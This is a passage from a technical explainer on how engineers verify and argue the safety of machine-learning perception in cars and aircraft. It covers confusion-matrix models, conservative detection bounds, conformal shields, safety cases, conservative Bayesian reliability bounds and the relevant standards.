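Within each period, the model still draws a new answer at every move. Separate tables for bright and dark images account for errors that persist because of the light, but not for those caused by a dirty lens or worn paint on one stretch of the line. The researchers advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified.

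### Stopping for a pedestrian on the pavement

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) had already used confusion matrices in this way for a simulated car. The classifier labels a fixed spot on the pavement as containing a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The car must stop just before the spot if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. At each step, it can change its speed by one unit.

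In their first example, the classifier recognizes a pedestrian with probability 10/15, calls her an object with probability 2/15 and sees nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 has just enough room to stop if it slows down at every step. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it slow down, but only "pedestrian" makes it stop at the end. It therefore needs either of those answers nine times in a row and then "pedestrian":

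(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

The paper prints the result as 0.895, but the product is 0.0895, so the car stops correctly about 9% of the time.

Here, assuming that errors are independent makes the car look less safe than it might be. If the classifier gave the same answer throughout the approach, the car would stop whenever that answer was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time. Persistent errors are worse when one correct detection is enough to save the pedestrian, but they may be better when the controller needs a long series of correct answers. An engineer therefore cannot assume that independence always gives the higher estimate of safety.

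Badithela and colleagues then varied the classifier's recall and precision. Recall is the share of pedestrians it finds, or one minus the miss rate, and precision is the share of its pedestrian detections that are correct. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop for an object or an empty pavement. No setting was best for both the requirement to stop for pedestrians and the requirement not to stop without a reason. Developers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall, which makes the second requirement harder to meet. The car was more likely to stop for pedestrians at lower speeds, because the classifier had more chances to correct an earlier mistake.

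Precision is a poor starting point for such a model because it depends on how common pedestrians are. The researchers convert it into error rates as if the three situations were equally common. When recall and precision are both 90%, their conversion gives a false-positive rate of 5%. On a road where one frame in a hundred shows a pedestrian, the same recall and precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

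### Bounds that allow for differences within a state

A row of a confusion matrix also averages over situations in which the error rate may differ. In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft 1.7 metres from the line and one 4.7 metres away belong to the same distance band, although the network may classify one much more accurately than the other. If the aircraft spends most of its time in the part of the band where the network makes more errors, the average will be lower than the actual error rate.

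Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for this by replacing each single probability with a range. Their example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only while its camera system detects it. They build the range in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bands.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of detection in each band. The intervals have to be wide enough that all of them are right together with the required confidence. With 42 bands of 5 metres and an overall confidence of 95%, each needs a level of about 99.9%.
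3. Fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance to the whole dataset, and widen each interval in both directions by the amount the curve changes within that band.

Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 frames in one band. The 99.9% confidence interval is roughly 87% to 93%. If the fitted curve changes by 4 percentage points across the band, widening the interval by that much on each side gives a final range of 83% to 97%. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest possible probabilities of a safe stop, given that every detection probability lies within its range.

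The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. In 500 further runs, the braking system started 50 metres from the Prius at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330. The estimated probability of a safe stop was therefore 34%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 38%.

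For every band width tested, the full method's range contained this whole interval. Without the third step, the method was reliable only for narrow bands. The older method puts the measured frequencies straight into the model, and it gives a range only because the model of the car's movement leaves some details open. That range never contained the true probability, however narrow the bands were. This is direct evidence that an exact calculation based on measured error rates can be wrong even in a simulator.

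The guarantee assumes that the true probability of detection never varies more within a band than the fitted curve does, which the data cannot prove. Cleaveland and colleagues say that their experiments largely supported this assumption, and they leave a theoretical study for later. The Clopper–Pearson intervals from the second step are also probably too narrow, because the 181,000 results come from only 500 approaches, with an average of 362 similar frames each. The final ranges may have contained the truth partly because the third step made them so wide. The researchers acknowledge that the results are quite conservative for wide bands, which limits their use in showing that a good system is safe.

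### Controllers that allow for perception errors

In all these studies, the controller acts on the classifier's answer as if it were certain. Engineers can also design the controller around the errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues built their TaxiNet analysis on their earlier method, DeepDECS, which constructs a controller with a probabilistic safety guarantee instead of checking an existing one. DeepDECS runs verification checks on each image, such as a test of local robustness, and gives the controller the verdict. It splits the confusion matrix by verdict, so the model has one set of error rates for images that pass and another for those that fail. An automatic search can then find a rule such as "continue if the check passes, and slow down if it fails".

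DeepDECS uses the proof of local robustness as evidence of whether the classifier's answer is right. This evidence is useful if classifiers are right more often on images that pass the check, and the confusion matrix measures how useful it is. DeepDECS uses the measured frequencies without confidence intervals, so the resulting guarantee does not account for sampling error. The check must also run between one frame and the next, which rules out proofs that take minutes.

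*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) lets the controller choose its own actions but blocks dangerous ones. The first step is to build a shield, which lists the permitted actions for each true state. An action is permitted if the best possible controller could then keep the probability of failure within the next *n* moves at or below a limit λ. This calculation assumes perfect perception, so it involves no images. In operation, conformal prediction turns each image into a set of states that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are permitted in every state in the set.

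In the TaxiNet model, for example, the set for one image might contain "on the line, pointing straight" and "on the line, pointing right". Turning right is safe in the first state but exceeds the 35-degree limit in the second, so the shield blocks it. If the set contained both "far left, pointing left" and "far right, pointing right", no action would be safe in both states, and the shield would block every action. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the system could then stop or hand control to a person. A less accurate network produces larger sets, so the system is left without a safe action more often.

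If perception is perfect and the aircraft starts safe and never gets stuck, the probability of failure over *m* moves is provably at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ. At λ = 1%, this is 26% for 30 moves, so λ has to be very small for a long journey. With imperfect perception, the aim is a weaker guarantee for a single move, that the permitted action is probably safe if perception is perfect from then on. In the TaxiNet experiments, the new shield could reduce the probability of failure compared with a shield that trusted the network's single best answer.

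Even the guarantee for a single move is hard to establish, because conformal prediction requires the calibration images to come from the same source as the images in operation. The shield changes how the aircraft moves, and therefore which positions the camera records. A rate of 95% per image is also low for a whole journey, since the true state would be missing from the set an average of 1.5 times over 30 moves. To keep the probability of any omission below 5%, whether or not the errors are independent, the rate would have to be at least 99.83% per image. That would make the sets larger, so the aircraft would get stuck more often.

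## Weighing tests and proofs in a safety argument

Someone who has to approve a car must draw one conclusion from different kinds of evidence, such as measured miss rates, a proof about the braking software and a series of test stops. Engineers set out the reasoning in a safety case, or assurance case, a structured argument for one top claim. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes its purpose as justifiable confidence that the top claim is true. Sub-claims support the top claim, and each rests on evidence or an explicit assumption.

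### A safety case for the pedestrian classifier

Suppose the classifier of the running example controls automatic braking. With a false-positive rate of 1% and 30 frames a second, it raises a false alarm about every three seconds, so the braking software waits until five of the last ten frames show a pedestrian. The engineers want to support this top claim:

*In daylight in one city, at up to 30 mph, the car stops in time for at least 99.8% of the pedestrians who step out with enough room for it to stop. It brakes for no reason at most once in 10,000 miles.*

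| Sub-claim | Support | What the operator has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| In all but 0.1% of encounters, the classifier finds the pedestrian in five of ten frames in time | Measured: 3,000 separate encounters without a failure | Changes in the mix of encounters |
| After five such reports, the software always orders full braking | Proof about the program code, plus tests | Software updates |
| After the order, the car stops in the available room in all but 0.05% of cases | Measured: 6,000 test stops without a failure | Worn tyres and brakes |
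| The car brakes for no reason at most once in 10,000 miles | Measured: 30,000 miles without a false stop | New kinds of road |
| Small differences between cameras cause no extra misses | Proof of local robustness around test images | Dirt, ageing lenses |
| Encounters in service resemble those in the test | Assumption | Light, weather and road type on every trip |
| The car runs the version that the engineers tested | Assumption | The installed version, at every start |

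The table leaves out the miss rate of 1.2% per frame because the top claim is about encounters, and a miss can persist from frame to frame.

The proof about the braking software is strong evidence because engineers can write down exactly what that software should do. The proof about cameras is weak evidence, since it covers only 900 of the 1,000 pedestrian images and the sub-claim has to hold in nearly all encounters. Repeating the measured test with the production cameras would give better evidence and would also cover differences larger than ε.

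The engineers can add the measured limits, because the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, even if they have a common cause. The limits for the classifier and the brakes add up to 0.15%, which leaves 0.05% of the permitted 0.2% for the software. The chances that the limits are wrong also add, so two limits that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with at least 90% confidence. To get 95% confidence for both together, the engineers need about 3,700 encounters and 7,400 stops.

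If evaluators cannot find enough encounters to test the classifier to the required error rate, they can require less of the classifier and more of another part of the system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how British nuclear assessors did this for the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the main protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted that the software met this limit based on its development process and analysis of its code, and statistical tests later supported the claim.

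In the car, the backup could be a lidar that finds nine in ten of the pedestrians the camera misses. The classifier could then be allowed to fail in 1% of encounters instead of 0.1%. But the engineers would have to measure the lidar's success rate in encounters where the camera had missed the pedestrian, since fog can make both sensors fail. The lidar would have to find the pedestrian in at least 29 such encounters without a failure.

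### Failure-free trials after a proof

The proof about the braking software leaves some doubt, because the specification may omit a case and the verifier may have a bug. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the software never fails. If she assumes that it otherwise always fails, which is the worst case, the probability of failure in the next encounter is 10%, or 50 times the limit in the top claim. Tests can remove most of this doubt, since software that always failed would fail the first one.

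Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for calculating how much doubt remains. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed it, mostly at City, University of London. In any Bayesian calculation, the assessor first states her beliefs as a probability distribution, called the prior, then updates it with the test results. Few experts can honestly state a whole distribution for a failure rate, so in the conservative method the assessor states only one or two numbers, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

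Let θ be the probability that the software never fails, and let *n* be the number of trials without a failure.

1. Use a two-point prior, with probability θ on a failure probability of zero and 1 − θ on some failure probability *q*.
2. Software with failure probability *q* passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the expected failure probability after the trials is (1 − θ) *q* (1 − *q*)ⁿ ÷ [ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ ].
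3. The divisor is at least θ, so the result is at most (1 − θ)/θ × *q* (1 − *q*)ⁿ.
4. The worst *q* is 1/(n + 1), where *q* (1 − *q*)ⁿ is just below 1/(e·n), with e ≈ 2.718.

expected failure probability ≤ (1 − θ) ÷ (θ · e · n)

For θ = 0.9 and *n* = 10,000, the bound is 0.111 ÷ 27,183, or about 4 in a million. It holds however the assessor distributes the remaining 10% across possible failure probabilities, because an average of *q* (1 − *q*)ⁿ cannot exceed its maximum. For 1,000 trials, Bishop and colleagues calculated an exact worst case of 39 in a million, while this formula gives 41.

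The worst fault is one that appears about once in *n* trials, because a more frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a rarer one does less harm. The table gives the bound in failures per million trials.

| Probability that the software never fails | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 368 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 41 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.037 |

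Raising θ from 90% to 99% therefore has the same effect as running eleven times as many trials. In the safety case, 10,000 trials of the braking software reduce its share of the risk to 0.0004%, far below the 0.05% allowed. The 0.0004% is an average over the assessor's beliefs, while the 0.1% for the classifier is a confidence limit, so the two are not strictly comparable. But the first is so much smaller that more work on the proof would hardly make the car safer, while testing the classifier in more encounters might reveal a real problem.

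A prior that looks cautious can lead to a very optimistic prediction. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) discusses an assessor who treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely if the software has a fault. Before any test, this is very pessimistic, because it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average. But software that bad would fail almost at once, so a few successes nearly rule it out. If the prior probability that the software has no faults is θ = 0.9, then after 10,000 trials without failure the expected failure probability is about one in a billion, more than 3,000 times lower than the worst case.

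The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. If they judge success by the same specification as the proof, they will overlook any dangerous behaviour that the specification allows. A single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability that the software never fails drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, arguing that when a product with a reputation for perfection fails, its makers should normally withdraw it and look for the fault.

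The value of θ has to come from experience. An organization might have built many similar products with the same methods and found no faults in them after years of use, or it might know what share of faults its verification usually catches. Neither record can prove that a past product had no faults, so Strigini and Povyakalo also allow a prior in which the good software has a tiny failure probability instead of zero. They acknowledge that such evidence is not widely available.

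A high θ is especially useful for systems with a long life, because the probability of never seeing a failure is at least θ, however long the system runs. Under US aviation guidance, catastrophic failures should not be expected in the entire life of an aircraft type, which engineers usually express as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Being 90% sure that the software has no fault that could cause such a failure would arguably satisfy the wording. But few people would accept the aircraft if, in the remaining 10% of cases, it would crash on one flight in a hundred, so Strigini and Povyakalo want tests that also limit the failure rate if the software does have a fault.

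### A classifier that has already failed

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) intended this kind of reasoning for systems "sufficiently simple that they are 'possibly perfect'", and an image classifier is not that simple. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a later paper on the same method, acknowledges that automated-vehicle software "cannot be expected to be fault-free". The classifier in the running example missed 12 pedestrians in its test, so the probability that it never misses one is zero, and the formula gives no bound.

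One reply is to apply the formula to a narrower claim. The assessor can hold a high θ for the braking software, or for a simple safety channel that stops the car when lidar detects anything within a fixed distance. She could even apply the formula to a proved property of the classifier, such as giving the same answer when a frame gets uniformly darker by up to 10 levels. The result would limit failures of that property, but not the miss rate.

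The other reply is to argue for a low failure rate instead of perfection. Suppose earlier versions of the classifier all failed in fewer than 0.05% of encounters, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one will too. Before testing, the worst-case expected failure probability is just over 10%. Bishop and colleagues calculate that it falls to 0.054% after 1,000 encounters without a failure. Further successes bring it closer to 0.05% but never below, because the assessor has stated no belief in a lower rate.

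### Road tests with 90% or 10% prior confidence

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the second reply to automated cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They supposed that a company aims for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used. The company then drives its cars without a death until it can claim, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

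In the worst case, the cars either just meet the company's goal or are just worse than human drivers. Each mile without a death makes the bad case slightly less credible. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the good case, so the distance depends on the odds at the start:

miles = ln(increase in odds) ÷ (human death rate − goal)

| Confidence in the goal beforehand | Odds at the start | Increase needed | Miles without a death |
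|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 times | 69 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 times | 273 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 times | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues published the first and last distances, and the middle one follows from the same formula. That middle distance, for an assessor who starts with even odds, is almost equal to Kalra and Paddock's classical estimate of 275 million miles, which used no prior belief, although confidence has a different meaning in the two methods.

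The saving of 200 million miles depends entirely on the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from backup systems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. That is plausible for the software that stops a car, but less plausible for the decision when to stop, because something must still recognize the danger. The 90% is an illustration and does not come from any actual system's record.

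A single death during the test greatly changes the distance required. To support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles if one death occurs. In the worst-case prior for this case, a good car causes one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate that the researchers thought possible, so a death during the test strongly suggests a bad car. If the lowest rate is one in 10¹² miles instead, the assessor needs 2.2 billion miles. The required distance therefore depends heavily on a lowest rate that nobody can measure. Waymo's 271 million miles already include two fatal crashes, so the distances calculated for a record without deaths do not apply to Waymo.

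Software updates also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to safety arguments, requires tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues relax this rule by asking how confident the assessor is that a new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, an assessor who is certain of this needs no further test miles. At 99% confidence, the new version must drive 19 million more miles, and at 80% it must drive 170 million. Retraining a classifier improves some answers and makes others worse, so 99% confidence may be hard to justify.

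### A monitor for unfamiliar frames

The assumption that conditions in service resemble those in the test needs to be monitored while the car is driving. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose combining such monitoring with a statistical guarantee for the whole system. They think failures of neural networks are too easy to find for any network to be considered possibly perfect, but that a network with a monitor might still be safe enough.

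Their monitor resembles the guard on TaxiNet in that it looks at the network's internal values. It works in four steps:

1. Record the internal values for many labelled frames and group similar ones.
2. Enclose each group in a box, and mark the box as good or bad according to whether the network was right.
3. In operation, accept the network's answer if the new frame falls in a good box, and reject it if the frame falls in a bad one.
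4. Estimate the error rate within each box, and the share of future frames that the boxes will cover.

To support a claim that the error rate in a good box is below 1%, the engineers need about 300 fresh, independent frames from that box with no errors, by the rule of three. Doing this for a thousand boxes would take about 300,000 frames.

The guarantee for the whole system would state that, with high confidence, the probability of breaking a safety requirement is below some limit. Bensalem and colleagues want to express the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the car always stops before it reaches a pedestrian", and to test it in simulation. If the classifier's failures are independent of failures elsewhere in the system, a single error rate for the classifier is enough. If the failures are connected, as when glare hides a pedestrian and also disables another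 sensor, the analysis has to track the error probability for each input.

The proposal is incomplete because the researchers leave the formula that combines the box estimates to future work. They point out that a monitor that rejected every frame would also meet the guarantee, but the car would never move. An operator therefore has to measure how often the monitor rejects good frames as well as how often it accepts bad ones.

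*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to treat false alarms and misses separately. In the paper's example, a monitor either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log of 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions contains two false alarms and two misses. Many real logs would record these as four failures, without separating the two types. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

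In their model, the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm are both shares of all decisions. Two misses in 50,000 decisions is a share of 0.004%, but if only 200 of those decisions called for an intervention, the system missed 1% of the cases that needed one. False alarms are also hard to recognize, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Working out what would have happened without braking requires a model of how other road users behave.

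### What standards and regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for machine learning. It published a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each field of aviation.

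ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without any component being faulty, such as those caused by a camera system that doesn't work reliably in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448 and the older functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, to AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in any field.

| Document | Does it require error rates? | Does it require proofs? |
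|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI framework | In effect yes, for validation and performance monitoring | No; it names robustness testing |
| ISO 21448 | In effect yes, for validation | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not as such; it asks for a convincing argument | Not as such |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No | No; it guides those who choose to attempt them |

The first row is based on a 2026 discussion paper in which EASA expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Validating or monitoring a classifier requires counting its errors. The two rows on road vehicles are based on Salako and Muhammad, who report that ISO 21448 calls for verification, validation and checks during operation, and that ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on assurance claims. A manufacturer could apparently use a proof under either document, but would have to explain what the proof contributes.

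The documents leave much of the method to the manufacturer. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that standards offered only high-level principles, and a research report for EASA says more work is needed to find practical ways to comply. An engineer with 3,000 encounters and a proof about the braking software would still have to persuade the assessor that this is the right evidence.

She would also have to decide how confident the assessor needs to be. Bishop and colleagues found in 2011 that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, set bands of failure probability without specifying how sure anyone had to be that a system was within its band. A British advisory group on nuclear safety had discussed adding a duty to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" to the existing duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, but nobody had taken up the suggestion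 at that time.
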